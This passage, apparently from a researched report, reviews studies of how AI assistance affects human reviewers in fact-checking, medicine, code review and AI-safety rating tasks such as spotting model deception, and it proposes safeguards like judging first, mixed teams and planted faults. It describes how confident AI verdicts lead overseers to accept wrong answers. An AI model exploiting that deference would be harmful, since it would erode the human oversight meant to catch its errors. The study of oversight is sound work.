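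The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. Unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was correct and 61.5% when it was wrong. With only search results and quotations, raters were right 79.3% and 64.0% of the time, respectively. The evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict alone didn't cause significant harm, but a verdict with a confidence level did. Showing two opposing arguments avoided the harm but didn't help, possibly because raters ignored so much text.

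The most accurate arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a majority vote of raters who had evidence when it wasn't. This arrangement was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% for raters with no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The benefit also didn't last as raters gained practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer helped significantly, and the full output with a verdict and confidence level made raters less accurate. More capable raters have less to gain from the AI's research, and they make more correct judgments that the AI could overturn. Practice, whether at fact-checking or with the assistant, didn't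 protect them from misleading assistance.

Evidence can mislead people too, particularly when it accompanies an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When they had answered correctly and the model then gave wrong advice, they kept their answer 92% of the time if no cited source supported the advice. If one did, they kept it only 35% of the time, so answering first hadn't protected them. However, the physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the advice, and those who found the advice convincing may have been more likely to say that one did.

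Evidence may also arrive too late to influence a decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared AI summaries of patient information, with and without recommendations, in simulated medical emergencies. Neither the summaries nor the added recommendations significantly affected accuracy. In about half the decisions, participants chose an initial answer before receiving the patient's examination results.

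Offering several answers instead of one verdict seems a weak safeguard. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 raters on tasks related to AI safety, such as spotting deception or unsafe actions. One form of assistance listed up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons. On questions the model got wrong when working alone, committees of three raters were right 37% of the time unaided and 21% with this help. With another form, which divided the task into smaller questions, accuracy fell from 36% to 22%.

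Raters often overlooked a correct answer on the list. On one set of questions about deception, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time. The researchers didn't assign raters to conditions in a way that isolates the effect of assistance, but these results agree with those of the randomised experiments. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether judging first preserves more human corrections, so judging first is still a proposal for these safety tasks.

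### What a review team could do

Among the available procedures, unaided-first review has the best direct evidence. Tufano and colleagues suggested it for code review, with the AI's review shown last, and the teaching experts in *EduPanel* scored videos this way. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends an independent first reading and a record of every time a pathologist overrules the AI.

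Its main weakness is that people may reject good advice after they have made up their minds. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their own judgment. They kept 84% of their correct decisions when the AI was wrong, but they also kept 41% of their wrong decisions when it was right. Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice from the start.

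In the earlier example of three reviewers and ten faults, the reviewers would together find 7.90 faults if they all started from the same tool's list and 8.75 without it. If they read the code first and then accepted 80% of the tool's correct warnings about faults they had missed, they would find 9.49. If they accepted only 5%, roughly the rate at which the veterinary radiologists revised their decisions, they would still find 8.86. Individually, though, each would then find 5.15 faults, fewer than the 5.6 they would find by starting from the list. A team with one reviewer per change might therefore do better to show a good tool's list immediately, while a team with three would do better to show it later.

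Time and annoyance are harder to predict. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they judged first, but the doctors who judged first averaged 57 seconds more per case. The difference could be chance, though it grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and make people worse at the task. A team could limit the burden by requiring a first judgment only for important changes.

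*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a peer-review trial in which reviewers write a first report, then either receive AI feedback or spend the same extra time reviewing unaided. This would separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of a second look. The researchers would count both newly found major problems and correct criticisms that reviewers withdrew or weakened without good reason.

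Some reviewers could also work without the tool throughout. In the example, a team with one aided and two unaided reviewers would find 8.90 faults, more than if all three or none used the tool. Evidence that people and models make different mistakes supports this approach. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were right and one of the models was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* also argues that, in screening eye photographs, an arbitrator can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. A mixed team is still a proposal, though, because these studies compare judgments rather than teams at work.

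The unaided reviewers would miss some faults that the tool could have shown them, and someone has to combine the results. That is easy if the team can check every complaint, but harder if it has to choose between two answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and confidence measures for making that choice. Even with the best rule for each combination, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those from the better source alone.

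Unaided review also costs more. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many human ratings to collect if an AI cheaply rates everything, based on how well the AI's ratings predict the human ones. This suits a team estimating average quality, but a team looking for one dangerous fault may need more human ratings than the formula gives.

Reviewers should also judge the work independently of their colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. A reviewer without the tool may therefore lose much of their independence if they read a colleague's comments first.

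One proposal is to give each reviewer a different tool, which would let everyone keep some assistance. This works only if the tools miss different things. Shi and colleagues compared two models and found that their errors correlated at 0.60, while human and model errors correlated at 0.41. A second model would therefore probably add less variety than an unaided person. Teams would also have to pay for several tools and learn the weaknesses of each, and a reviewer who changed tools often might never become fluent in any.

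Deliberately planted faults could show whether any of these procedures preserves attention. Researchers already use them in experiments, including one described in NEJM Clinician that involved 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Even after this training, doctors who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received suggestions without errors. Having a working review team plant faults regularly is this report's own proposal. The team would need to plant them in the work itself, in places that the tool doesn't flag, and compare how often reviewers find them with and without the tool.

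A small number of seeded faults gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find 10 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Someone also has to remove every seeded fault before the work goes into use. Reviewers may resent the test, or learn to recognise seeded faults without getting better at finding real ones.

Finally, a team could assign each reviewer some areas that the tool didn't flag. This is also a proposal, but the chess players' eyes kept returning to the familiar win, which suggests that a specific assignment might work better than advice to look beyond the list. A reviewer who has to explain what lines 200 to 260 do can't finish the task by rereading the warnings. Reviewers would spend much of that time on sound code, so the team could choose the areas partly by how much damage a fault there would cause and partly at random.
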